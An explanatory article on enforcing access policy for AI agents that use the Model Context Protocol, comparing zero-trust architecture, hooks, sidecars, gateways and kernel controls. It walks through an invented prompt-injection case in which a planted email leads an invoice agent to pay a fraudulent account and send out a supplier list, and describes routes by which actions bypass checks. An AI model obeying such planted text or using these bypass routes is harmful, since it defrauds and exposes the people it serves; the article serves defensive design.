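# Policy enforcement between users, models, tools and external servers in AI agent deployments

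## The parts of an agent deployment and the basic terms of access control

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and surrounding software carries them out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in a brief on agent security that the term has no settled definition. The Forum's working description is a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a file or creates a payment. Policy enforcement for agents means deciding which tool calls may go ahead and blocking the rest.

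Many agents reach their tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it released the current revision on July 28, 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May, calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services and concludes that it has spread faster than its security model has developed.

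### The path of one request

In an invented example, a company's accounts employee asks an agent to pay the supplier invoices that match a purchase order. The agent uses three MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools and answer requests to use them. Two are remote. The mail server reads and sends the employee's email, and the finance server creates payments in the company's accounting system. The third, the file server, runs on the employee's computer and reads the folders that hold the purchase orders and the supplier list. Under company policy, a payment of up to €5,000 needs no second approver.

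The program on the employee's screen is the host application, which runs the agent, calls the model and executes the tool calls the model proposes. It contains three Model Context Protocol (MCP) clients, which send MCP requests. In the protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client communicates with exactly one server, and the host creates the clients and controls their permissions.

1. Each client sends its server a `tools/list` request. The server returns the names and descriptions of its tools, with the inputs each one expects.
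2. The employee types the instruction. The host application sends it to the model together with the conversation so far and the tool descriptions.
3. The model returns a proposal, for example to call `create_payment` with a supplier's name, an account number and the amount €1,200.
4. The host application drops the proposal, shows it to the employee for approval, or hands it to the client for the finance server.
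5. The client sends the finance server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments.
6. The finance server checks the request and passes it to the accounting system, which makes the payment.
7. The result goes back through the server and the client to the host application, which adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. The model proposes another call or writes an answer for the employee.

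By the time the agent pays anything, this loop has already run several times, to fetch the email and to open the purchase order.

The model only proposes actions. It has no connection to the finance server and no password for the accounting system, and no money moves until other software acts on what the model wrote. In the message flow in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model selects a tool and the client sends the call. The same page less precisely describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically, which can obscure the client's role. Every action an agent takes therefore passes through ordinary software that can refuse it before it has any effect.

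The developer of the host application decides whether it refuses any proposed tool calls. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Because these are only recommendations ("SHOULD" in technical standards), a host application that executes every proposed call without asking anyone can still conform to the protocol.

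MCP also covers only part of the path. The Model Context Protocol documentation limits the standard to the exchange of context and does not specify how an application uses its model. Inspecting only MCP traffic therefore misses the host application's request to the model. That request often goes to another company's computers over that company's own interface, and it carries everything the conversation has collected so far, including invoices and bank details.

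The protocol's separation of servers has a similar gap. By design, a server cannot read the whole conversation or look into another server; the full history stays with the host application. But the host application gives the results from all the servers to one model, which can copy text from one server's result into the arguments of a call to another. An email can therefore influence a payment even though the mail server and the finance server never exchange a message.

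Replies also need attention, because a server can answer a call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation from the user. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Until July 2026, a server could send such requests unprompted, and the NSA singled out this practice of servers querying clients as a source of new and poorly traced attack paths. The current revision puts these requests in replies, which simplifies the traffic, but a server can still ask the user for information that the user should not give it.

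### Remote servers and local servers

MCP was originally designed for a single application communicating with a server process on the same machine, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which houses the protocol. Remote servers came into wide use later. Local and remote servers differ in ways that determine where checks can be placed.

The client starts a local server as a subprocess. In the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the two programs exchange messages over the subprocess's standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. Each message is one line and contains all the information about a request, since there is no header layer. The messages don't cross a network, so no network device can inspect a request to the invoice agent's file server. A subprocess normally runs with the same rights on the computer as the program that launched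 it. Unless someone confines the file server, it can open any file that the employee can open, regardless of which tools it lists, and it can make its own internet connections.

A remote server is an independent process that can handle many clients. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each message as a separate HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser uses to submit a form. The `Mcp-Method` header repeats the request type from the body, and `Mcp-Name` repeats the tool name, so equipment between the client and server can recognise a call to `create_payment` without reading the body. The amount and account number appear only in the body unless the server's developers have marked them to be copied into headers. Any server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it. Otherwise, a caller could put an allowed tool's name in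 the header to get past a check and name a different tool in the body.

"Local" describes where the server process runs and how the client reaches it, but does not guarantee that the data stays on the machine. A local server can use standard input and output, or it can listen for HTTP on the same computer. If it uses HTTP, the specification recommends that it accept connections only from that computer.

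MCP requests have also been stateless since the July revision. The protocol no longer has sessions, and each request carries its own protocol version and capabilities. A server cannot assume that a payment request is safe just because an earlier request on the same connection was valid.

### What it means to check a request

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. The inclusion of processes matters for agents because the immediate caller at the finance server is a program. Authorization, in one of the definitions NIST lists, is the decision to permit or deny that caller access to something. The finance server authenticates the caller when it examines the access token, a credential sent with the request, and authorizes the request when it establishes that the token's holder may create payments.

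Using MCP does not ensure authentication or authorization. The specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves developers to decide what those controls are. The NSA found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those which include it often fail to separate permissions, such as permission to read a record and permission to delete it.

A policy is the set of rules that a check applies. NIST's *Glossary* for its work on zero trust, a security model in which every access decision is based on current evidence and network location is no reason for trust, splits the checking into two jobs. The decision point evaluates the policy, and the enforcement point carries out the decision by allowing, changing or stopping the request. For the invoice agent, the decision point compares the amount with €5,000 and looks for a second approval if the amount is higher.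 The enforcement point is whatever software holds the payment back in the meantime. One program can do both jobs, but it helps to ask about them separately because they fail in different ways. Decisions go wrong when the rule is bad or a necessary fact is missing, while enforcement fails when requests can get around it.

An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never pay more than €5,000 without approval", is neither of these. It may well make the model less likely to propose a forbidden action, but it can't block the action once the model has proposed it.

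*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for judging such checks, four of which apply directly to the invoice agent.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. The finance server's payment limit would protect very little if the host application could also run shell commands and read a password for the accounting system from a file on the same computer. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For example, an approval stored under a supplier's name would still be there after the supplier's account number had changed.

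Least privilege means that every program and user has only the rights its job requires. The invoice agent needs the right to create payments, but not to change the approval limit. The NSA describes a failure of least privilege involving an MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Users gave the server's tools blanket access to act for them in both private and public repositories, so malicious or compromised tools could copy private content into public view.

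A system should also refuse by default and list what it permits, because this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone forgets to permit a legitimate tool, an employee complains within the day. With a list of forbidden tools, leaving out a dangerous one causes no visible failure, so the gap can stay open until somebody exploits it.

Separation of privilege requires two keys held by different people or programs, so that no single deception is enough to get past the control. The company applies this principle by requiring a second approver for payments above €5,000, but has chosen not to require one below that amount. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and a company that pays hundreds of small invoices a week has a fair reason for the exception.

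### Planted instructions and borrowed authority

All of these checks determine whether a caller is allowed to do something. An agent can pass them and still do something nobody at the company wanted, because it chooses its actions based on the text it reads.

Prompt injection is text planted in data the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls one type agent hijacking, in which an attacker inserts instructions into data an agent may take in, causing it to take unintended, harmful actions. This is possible because the model receives the employee's request and the body of a stranger's email as parts of one text, and nothing in that text reliably forces the model to treat the email purely as information. An attacker can plant text in a tool's description as well as in its results. In a demonstration the NSA recounts,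 the tool descriptions of a malicious MCP server caused a client to expose a user's WhatsApp messages, which the client could reach through a second, trusted server.

This kind of damage is known as the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. The paper tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

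The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to state which it was using for which file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. An MCP server that uses its own powerful credential for any caller has the same defect, even if no language model is involved. Agents make the trick much easier, because an outsider can reach the invoice agent just by sending an email, whereas the user at Tymshare had an account on the machine.

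Suppose one of the supplier emails contains an invoice and planted instructions to pay €4,800 into a new bank account and send the supplier list to an address outside the company. The mail server returns the email, the host application adds it to the conversation, and the model follows the instructions. It proposes a payment of €4,800, then proposes to read the supplier list and send a message with the list attached.

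Each of these calls comes from the employee's own agent and uses a tool the agent is meant to have. The payment is €200 below the limit. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that access control based on identity reveals little about the purpose of a request, the sensitivity of the data or where the data goes next, so an agent with legitimate access can still share information with the wrong recipient. The paper also argues that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing the rules on itself.

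The facts that would reveal the fraud were spread across the servers. The finance server received the amount and the new account number, but not the email. The file server received a request to read a file in a folder it serves. The mail server delivered the planted text and later received an outgoing message, with nothing to show that the attachment came from the supplier list. All of this passed through the host application, which had no rules about it. Which of these components, or what other component between them, could have stopped the payment, and which could have stopped the supplier list from leaving the company?

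## What zero-trust architecture contributes and lacks for agents

NIST and the cyber security agencies of five countries refer organisations that deploy agents to zero-trust architecture. The model was a response to a weakness in ordinary company networks, where a firewall protected the edge but anyone who got past it could reach many systems and move between them with little resistance. Remote work and cloud services then left many companies without a single edge to protect.

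*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account of zero trust. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request while treating the network as already compromised. The requester, called the subject, can be a person, an application or another non-human entity, so the definition covers agents.

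### From request to decision

Rose and colleagues split the decision point into two components. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision. The policy administrator passes the decision to the enforcement point and, if access is granted, generates any credential the session needs. The enforcement point opens, monitors and closes the connection. All three communicate on a channel separate from the company's ordinary traffic, so an ordinary program on the network cannot send commands to the enforcement point.

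If the company put its finance server behind this arrangement, the enforcement point would hold the agent's payment call while the policy engine looked at five kinds of evidence:

- the request itself, including the software that sent it
- the record of the subject and its privileges
- the state of the device
- the finance server's own requirements, such as a second login factor
- reports of current attacks

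One type of policy engine grants access only if every condition holds. Another combines the evidence into a weighted score and checks it against a threshold. Either type can judge each request alone or consider the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues prefer to use history, because an engine without it can miss an attack that stays within the subject's permitted role. In their example, a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day sets off an alert after suddenly requesting more than 100.

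Rose and colleagues also call for complete mediation, meaning that no resource should be reachable without passing an enforcement point. They compare the space behind an enforcement point to an airport's boarding area, where everyone is trusted because they went through security once. They put the checks as close to the resource as possible because an intruder gains less by entering a smaller space.

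### The seven tenets and the invoice agent

Rose and colleagues present seven tenets of zero trust as an ideal and accept that an organisation may not fully achieve every one.

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. The company therefore needs access rules for the mailbox, the purchase-order folder, the supplier list and the accounting system. It also needs them for the outside service that runs the model, which receives the bank details in the conversation.
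2. All communication needs protection, wherever on the network it starts. The finance server can't accept a payment call just because it came from the office. The local file server fits this tenet badly, since it exchanges text with the host application over a channel that identifies neither side.
3. Access to a resource lasts for one session, carries the least privilege the task needs, and does not extend to other resources. Permission to read mail gives the agent no permission to pay anyone. Rose and colleagues allow the check on the requester to have happened "sometime recently", which suits a person who logs in and works for an hour. An agent can read a hostile email seconds after the check. MCP no longer has sessions anyway, so the natural unit for a decision is the single call.
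4. Policy is dynamic and can depend on identity, software, the state of the device, behaviour and circumstances such as the time of day. The company could apply stricter rules to payments the agent proposes than to payments the employee types in. For that, the agent needs an identity of its own. If it borrows the employee's login, the policy engine can't tell them apart.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its devices and software. Here that means the laptop's updates, the version of the host application and the MCP servers on the machine. These measurements don't extend to the conversation. A fully updated laptop running approved software looks healthy even while the planted email sits in the model's input.
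6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the system repeats them when circumstances change, for example when a subject asks for a new resource or tries to modify one. A payment to an unfamiliar account could require the employee to confirm with a second login factor. The factor has to stay out of the agent's reach, or it proves nothing about the employee.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies. For the invoice agent this would include each tool call with its arguments. Rose and colleagues warn that such records attract attackers, and these ones would contain supplier account numbers.

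A company that followed all seven would be considerably safer than one that gave the agent a shared password and a permanent connection to the accounting system. A stolen mail credential would not give access to the finance server, and a compromised laptop might lose access before it could send a payment.

### Valid requests with the wrong purpose

The fraudulent payment of €4,800 is harder to prevent with zero trust. Zero trust checks whether this subject, on this device, may have access to this resource now, and the employee's agent on the employee's laptop passes that check.

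Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an insider or an attacker with stolen credentials may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. But a thief often has to work from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, which the policy engine can detect. Prompt injection leaves the identity, device and location unchanged. It changes only the reason for the request, which is not one of the policy engine's inputs.

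NIST's "Zero Trust Architecture" (2020) warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task the attacker has no right to perform. This is close to the problem AI agents now pose, but the warning was about programs that administer network security, and the paper offered no specific defence.

Rose and colleagues think that a policy engine that keeps a history of requests can mitigate even attacks that stay close to a subject's normal requests. But their examples are large departures, such as the jump to 100 personnel records, or an accountant who tries to access the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location. One more payment from an agent that makes payments all day is a much weaker sign of fraud.

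Some remedies fit within the zero-trust model. The company can write a rule that refuses a payment unless the account number matches the supplier's record, and have the policy engine apply it to every call. That rule would stop the fraudulent payment without any need to determine intent, provided the planted text can't also get the supplier's record changed. SP 800-207 calls for rules as granular as possible, though this one is finer than the distinctions it draws between reading and writing. The enforcement point would have to read the contents of the call, because opening and closing connections is too coarse a control.

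Short-lived permissions also suit agents. The agent could have permission to create payments only while a payment task is running, which would protect the accounts overnight. This would do little against planted text, because that text arrives during the task, when the agent has the permission.

The policy engine also accepts context as an input. If that context included the fact that the conversation contains mail from outside the company, the engine could require a person to approve the payment. Rose and colleagues allow for such an attribute but do not specify how to produce it, and the finance server never receives the email.

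SP 800-207 governs access to resources but has no mechanism for following data once a subject has read it, so zero trust alone is not enough to stop the supplier list from leaving. Some component also has to identify where the attachment came from and determine that the recipient should not have it.

Zero-trust architecture also lacks a record of what the employee originally asked for, which a check on intention would need. Software that the model cannot rewrite would have to keep that record. Even then, the record would not settle every case. The employee asked the agent to pay invoices that match a purchase order, and someone still has to write the rule for what counts as a match.

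### The official guidance of 2026

NIST has so far published more questions than guidance on agent security. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) seek public input on open problems in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper released on February 5 by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products. They ask how zero-trust principles apply to agents, how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded.

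Another question in the paper is how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. This is difficult because a statement of intent written by the model is least reliable when the model has followed planted text. The paper's proposal to track where prompts and input data came from, and to use that in policy decisions, seems more promising. It would supply the context that SP 800-207 leaves unspecified. The proposed project would also apply SP 800-207, and would cover agents inside an enterprise but not external agents from untrusted sources.

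The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November 10 conference session. The notice still describes the demonstration project as planned, so there is not yet a tested NIST design for agents that others can copy. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI" on much of the page.)

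*Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post by two of the paper's authors, draws on the comments and finds mostly old problems. People share their passwords with agents, and developers give agents long-lived keys that open far more than the task requires. Zero trust is spreading, but according to the post, many organisations still don't limit access to the moment it is needed. The post also warns against relying on human approval, since users who face constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. A reader replied that even when every identity is known and every authorization is valid, the organisation can lose track of whether the agent is still acting on the original intent.

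NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate consultation on securing agents. The Technology Policy Institute's summary of the filings, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), reports that the telecoms company Ericsson treats agents as "new insiders" under zero trust. The comparison is apt because zero trust is weakest against insiders with valid credentials. The summary also reports a consensus that NIST's digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

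The most detailed official advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced its release on May 1. The guidance recommends aligning agent controls with SP 800-207 and verifying identity and authorization through a central decision point for each request. The agent should present fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, and high-impact actions should use credentials issued only when needed.

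The agencies use a hypothetical case to explain why they insist on a new authorization decision for each request. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions to call sensitive account functions. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A new decision each time would have let the organisation refuse the account calls, and better separation between the agents would have contained the attack's spread.

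Their procurement case is closer to the invoice agent. A company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The fraud is harder to find because every action carries the trusted agent's verified identity, which makes the audit log look legitimate.

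Some of the advice goes beyond zero trust. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve high-impact actions, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend comparing an agent's current objective with an approved baseline before it acts. This would address intention directly, but they give it only one line and don't explain how software would make the comparison.

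The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out the invoice agent, which moves money and reads bank details. The advice seems slightly inconsistent with the same document's guidance on approving high-stakes actions, and the agencies presumably expect some organisations to go further than they recommend. Those organisations have little official guidance on how to distinguish a payment the employee wanted from one requested in an email.

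### Language models as the decision point

The six agencies also suggest that a second agent check new tasks against policy before execution. *Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, October 2026) goes much further by building the policy engine itself out of language-model agents. This is attractive because a model might detect a suspicious request that no administrator had thought to write a rule about.

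In their design, a policy engine agent receives each request and consults up to eight specialists. Three of them, which check identity, certificates and signs of attack, can each refuse the request outright. If any of these three refuses, the decision is final. If they all agree to allow it, the policy engine agent consults specialists in areas such as data access policy, device health and activity logs. Each specialist looks up relevant rules in its own collection and returns a trust score *s* and a confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1. A fixed formula then combines the answers:

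T = (c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ) / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The system allows the request if T reaches the threshold for the resource's network zone. A request that meets the 0.70 threshold of a low-sensitivity zone can fail the 0.85 threshold of a stricter one.

Averaging can let a request pass even when one specialist flags a possible policy violation. Suppose three specialists give a score of 1.0, with confidences of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.70, while the data access specialist flags a possible violation and gives 0.2 with a confidence of 0.5. T is about 0.86, so the request passes even in the strict zone, although a rule against the action would have stopped it.

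Roy and colleagues tested the system in a simulated military coalition network with 160 synthetic requests. It decided 95.0% correctly, wrongly allowing three requests and wrongly refusing five. An ordinary program that applied the same policies as fixed if-then rules got all 160 right.

The rule-based program took 0.7 milliseconds on a sample request. The language-model system took about 46 seconds when one of the first three specialists refused, and about 134 seconds when it consulted both groups. Five tool calls at the slower speed would add about 11 minutes to the invoice task. The language-model system handled fewer than one request a minute, and Roy and colleagues conclude that the prototype cannot enforce decisions in real time.

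These figures are a poor guide to what the approach could achieve. All the agents shared one copy of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on a machine without a graphics processor, and current models are far more capable. The choice of test is a bigger limitation, because the requests that deserved refusal had faults that fixed rules catch easily, such as failed login checks and outdated software. Roy and colleagues argue that their agents would cope better with new kinds of attack and adapt faster to new policies, but the 160 requests do not test either advantage.

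Planted text can also manipulate a decision maker that reads text. Each specialist's prompt includes the request details and the retrieved policies. If the invoice company used such a system, an attacker could send instructions to the specialists through the payment reference, or any other field that the planted email had caused the agent to fill in. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection and list it as an open question.

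They reply that the design limits the damage. One compromised specialist can block access but cannot grant it alone, because the others must also approve. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle, which works when the keys are independent. Here all the specialists run on the same model and read about the same request, so a sentence that causes one to err may well do the same to the rest. The argument is also weaker if the policy engine agent is compromised, because that agent chooses which specialists to consult and calls the tool that issues access tokens.

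A wrong refusal may also cut off a legitimate user for longer than one request, because the policy engine agent can revoke the requester's certificate and isolate its session after a refusal.

The fixed rules in the same experiment were faster and made no errors, and persuasion cannot change their decisions. They are the better choice for anything a company can state exactly, such as the €5,000 limit or the match between an account number and a supplier. A language model could then review the calls that pass. It could hold a call for a person's approval but not release one that the rules have stopped.

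## Choosing where the checks stand

A rule that compares an account number with the supplier's record works only where the software has both facts and every payment passes through it. Few places meet both conditions for more than a handful of rules. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, surveyed the policies that companies apply to AI applications, from privacy filters to business limits, and found no single mechanism that enforces them all. A company therefore has to decide where to put the check for each rule.

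### Connections that can carry a check

An agent deployment has six kinds of connection where a company might check requests:

- User to host application. A check here can establish who the employee is and save the original instruction before any outside text enters the conversation.
- Host application to model. A filter can remove bank details before the conversation goes to the model's provider, although the host application then has to put them back when the model proposes a payment.
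- MCP client to MCP server. A check here can stop a payment, or remove part of a result before the model reads it.
- MCP server to the service behind it. The finance server calls the accounting system here. If it uses one shared credential for everybody, the accounting system can't tell which employee or agent asked for the payment.
- Agent to agent. A purchasing agent might ask the invoice agent to pay a bill, and its message could carry planted text. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, compared 13 defences for MCP and found none that covers poisoned messages between agents.
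- Agent to the open internet. An agent that can run programs can upload the supplier list to a website without calling any MCP tool.

The last connection is easy to overlook because companies tend to think of an agent's actions as tool calls. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent can act. By their analysis, five of these avoid every check above the level of the operating system:

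- a tool built into the host application opens a file or connection directly
- a helper program on the same machine relays a request
- the agent hands a job to the machine's scheduler, which runs it later
- a program keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended
- a tool server sends a request back to the host application

The current MCP revision makes the last path easier to check, since it puts such requests in replies, which a gateway can read.

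### Seven positions compared

A hook is code that the host application runs before each tool call. A sidecar is an enforcement point that runs beside a single agent, outside that agent's control. A gateway is an intermediary that handles requests from many agents. The network edge is where traffic leaves the company for the internet.

| Position | Information available | Information missing | How requests can miss it | Who maintains it |
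|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the host application | User, tool name, arguments, earlier calls, the whole conversation | What a tool does once it is running | Programs that a tool starts; actions without a tool call; a different host application | The host application's developer, and whoever configures each installation |
| Sidecar | Arguments, results and earlier calls of one agent | The user's instruction and the origin of the data, unless the host application supplies them | Local servers that use standard input and output; any network route around the sidecar | A platform team, with one copy per agent |
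| Shared gateway | Arguments and results of calls from many agents, and the identity sent with each | The conversation; calls to local servers | Direct connections to a server; local servers | A central platform or security team |
| MCP server | Arguments, the caller's token, and the data its own tools return | The conversation; calls to other servers | Other routes to the same service, such as a stored password | The server's developer, often an outside company |
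| Service behind the server | Its own records, and its history with all callers | The agent's task; the user too, if the MCP server has one credential for everyone | Copies of the data held elsewhere | The service's owner or supplier |
| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, connections made | The user, the tool name, the meaning of a request | Actions on other machines; events that nobody set it to monitor | The team that manages the machine |
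| Network edge | Destination and volume, and the content if it can decrypt the traffic | Activity within a machine; the purpose of a request | Internal traffic; laptops connected elsewhere | The network or security team |

Checks placed where the most information about a tool call is available tend to miss actions that don't use one. Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions through real products in several arrangements, while a separate sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, recorded what happened. A hook covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials, took effect without any check. Adding a gateway behind the hook let the company check some tool calls a second time but still left eight actions unchecked.

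A kernel control had almost the opposite result, missing all seven tool calls but covering seven of the other eight actions. Together, a hook and a kernel control would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. This is a good reason to pair them, but the 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the comparison is untested analysis. Toyoda and colleagues also count an action as checked when it passes an enforcement point, even if the decision there was wrong.

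*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) implements that kernel control to cover cases such as a script that an agent writes and runs later. A hook can check the command that starts the script but not a `git commit` inside it. ActPlane added 1.9% to the running time of agent workloads and up to 8.4% to a heavy programming job, so the slowdown is not a serious objection. Its bigger limitation is that it doesn't inspect contents. It could stop the file server from connecting to the internet, but it couldn't distinguish a payment to the right account from a payment to the wrong one.

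Even when a request reaches a check, the information needed to apply the rule may be missing. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent up to 1,540 test requests through a wrapper around the agent's tools, a hook for a coding agent, an MCP gateway and a network proxy, all of which used the same decision point. The decision matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons where the hook, gateway or proxy could carry the request and get an answer.

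But the gateway and the hook each carried only three of the 859 tests of rules about destinations, while the proxy carried 831. Most of that gap came from the way Shaw's test software drove the gateway and the hook, so it is weak evidence about gateways in general. When a request arrived without a destination, the decision point marked the destination rule "not applicable" and allowed the call, which is a dangerous default. A company could write a list of permitted destinations, enforce it at a gateway that never supplies the destination, and have no control over where requests go.

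Shaw also found a defect in the hook. If a call contained an integer of 2⁵³ (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook never queried the decision point. Under the default setting for failures, it returned no verdict, and the call continued to the coding agent's own permission check. An attacker could exploit this by planting text that gets the model to add such a number to a call. The other three positions correctly refused the same requests. Shaw built the system under test, and other products will have different faults, but every extra position adds code that can have its own faults.

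Speed is a weak reason to prefer one position over another. On one laptop, the median decision took 40 milliseconds at the wrapper, 44 at the hook, 55 at the proxy and 92 at the gateway. A person waiting for a model to propose its next call would hardly notice the difference.

Maintenance matters more when choosing between a sidecar and a gateway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a central gateway as simpler to operate and audit, but a single point of failure and a possible bottleneck. It also describes combining the two, with sidecars applying each agent's own rules and passing calls to a gateway that applies rules spanning agents, such as a shared budget.

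Companies that already run sidecars for other software can't simply reuse them for agents. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), Envoy, a widely used sidecar proxy, makes decisions based on request headers and cannot interpret prompts or tool calls. Such a proxy could use MCP's headers to block calls to `create_payment`, but it couldn't single out a payment to the wrong account.

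Sidecars and gateways can check only the traffic that is routed through them. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends combining a sidecar with network rules that force traffic through it, and treating any channel not covered this way as unknown. *Mandato* (2026), a design for an MCP proxy, puts the restriction on the servers instead. They accept connections only from the proxy's cryptographic identity, so an agent that finds the finance server's address still can't use it directly.

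### The case for enforcement in the network

Tran and colleagues argue that the network is the natural place to control agents. They adapt Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks in which a central controller set the policy and simple switches enforced it. In their version for agents, a central control plane writes and distributes the rules, and a sidecar beside each agent intercepts tool calls, file access, memory operations and messages to other agents. The agent cannot reach the control plane, which takes no part in individual decisions.

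A router inside the sidecar chooses how to evaluate each request. Clear-cut requests go to fixed rules, such as lists of permitted tools. Requests whose safety depends on the situation go to a context-aware check, which gathers information about the data's sensitivity, the user's intent, the current task and the agent's recent calls. The sidecar then allows, changes or refuses the request, or asks a person. In the invoice example, the router would send a €6,000 payment to a fixed rule and an email with the supplier list attached to the context-aware check.

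Tran and colleagues want both fixed rules and rules about context because neither kind is enough alone. Fixed rules can keep an agent away from an unapproved destination but can't stop it from sending too much data to an approved one. Rules about context are no better than advice if the agent itself has to apply them. They propose turning norms about sharing into a function that the sidecar runs on every transfer, with the sender, the recipient, the task and the data's labels as inputs.

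The proposal seems to conflict with the end-to-end argument, a principle of network design that Saltzer, Reed and Clark set out in 1984 and that people often summarise as "keep the network dumb". Tran and colleagues read it more carefully, as advice to put a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can carry it out correctly and completely. They identify the agent as the relevant endpoint and conclude that the checks belong outside it, because planted text can manipulate it. They add that a sidecar observes every outgoing flow and can do the whole job itself.

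This is a convincing argument against trusting the model, but the agent also includes the host application, where a hook can apply fixed rules that planted text can't influence. A hook becomes unsafe if the agent can edit the hook's settings or run programs with the hook's rights. That is a real concern with coding agents, but much less of one with an invoice agent that has three narrow sets of tools.

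The accounting system is another endpoint of the payment. It holds the supplier's record, makes the payment and never reads the email, so it can check the account number correctly and completely. The end-to-end argument is a reason to put this check in the accounting system rather than the network.

Even by Tran and colleagues' own account, a sidecar does not remove the need for checks elsewhere. They accept that an attacker may mislead the context-aware check by manipulating the context the agent supplies. Their design covers only outgoing requests, so the planted email would still reach the model. The design also cannot control data once an outside service has received it. Agents that create other agents while running also remain an unsolved problem. A sidecar that handled only network traffic would also miss the invoice agent's local file server.

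Tran and colleagues present the architecture as a reference design and report no experiment or measurement. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) provide the nearest evidence in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, where they tested a proxy between an agent's tools and the services behind them. They argue that a service can check what a credential permits but not what the agent's task requires. An agent asked to summarise one project may hold a credential that opens many, and the service would allow every read. The proxy can refuse the extra reads and remove protected fields from a result before the model receives it.

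Across four models and simulated versions of two business services, the proxy cut the failure rate from 57.6% to 0.2% in the main comparison. A failure meant that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden action went through. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% instead of 79.1%, although the share of work that was both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. This strongly supports a check outside the model on this connection, but it doesn't test Tran and colleagues' router or control plane. Millstone and colleagues also assume that no call can bypass the proxy, and they leave messages between agents out of scope.

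Four answers contained a protected value that the model had worked out without receiving it. A check on individual exchanges can't prevent that kind of inference.

### The case for the earliest trustworthy point

InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, published in July 2026, draws on the experience of a team that runs several agents over MCP. It treats a gateway as necessary but insufficient, and proposes finding the "earliest trustworthy enforcement point" for each possible failure. That point is often inside a server or in the process that builds it.

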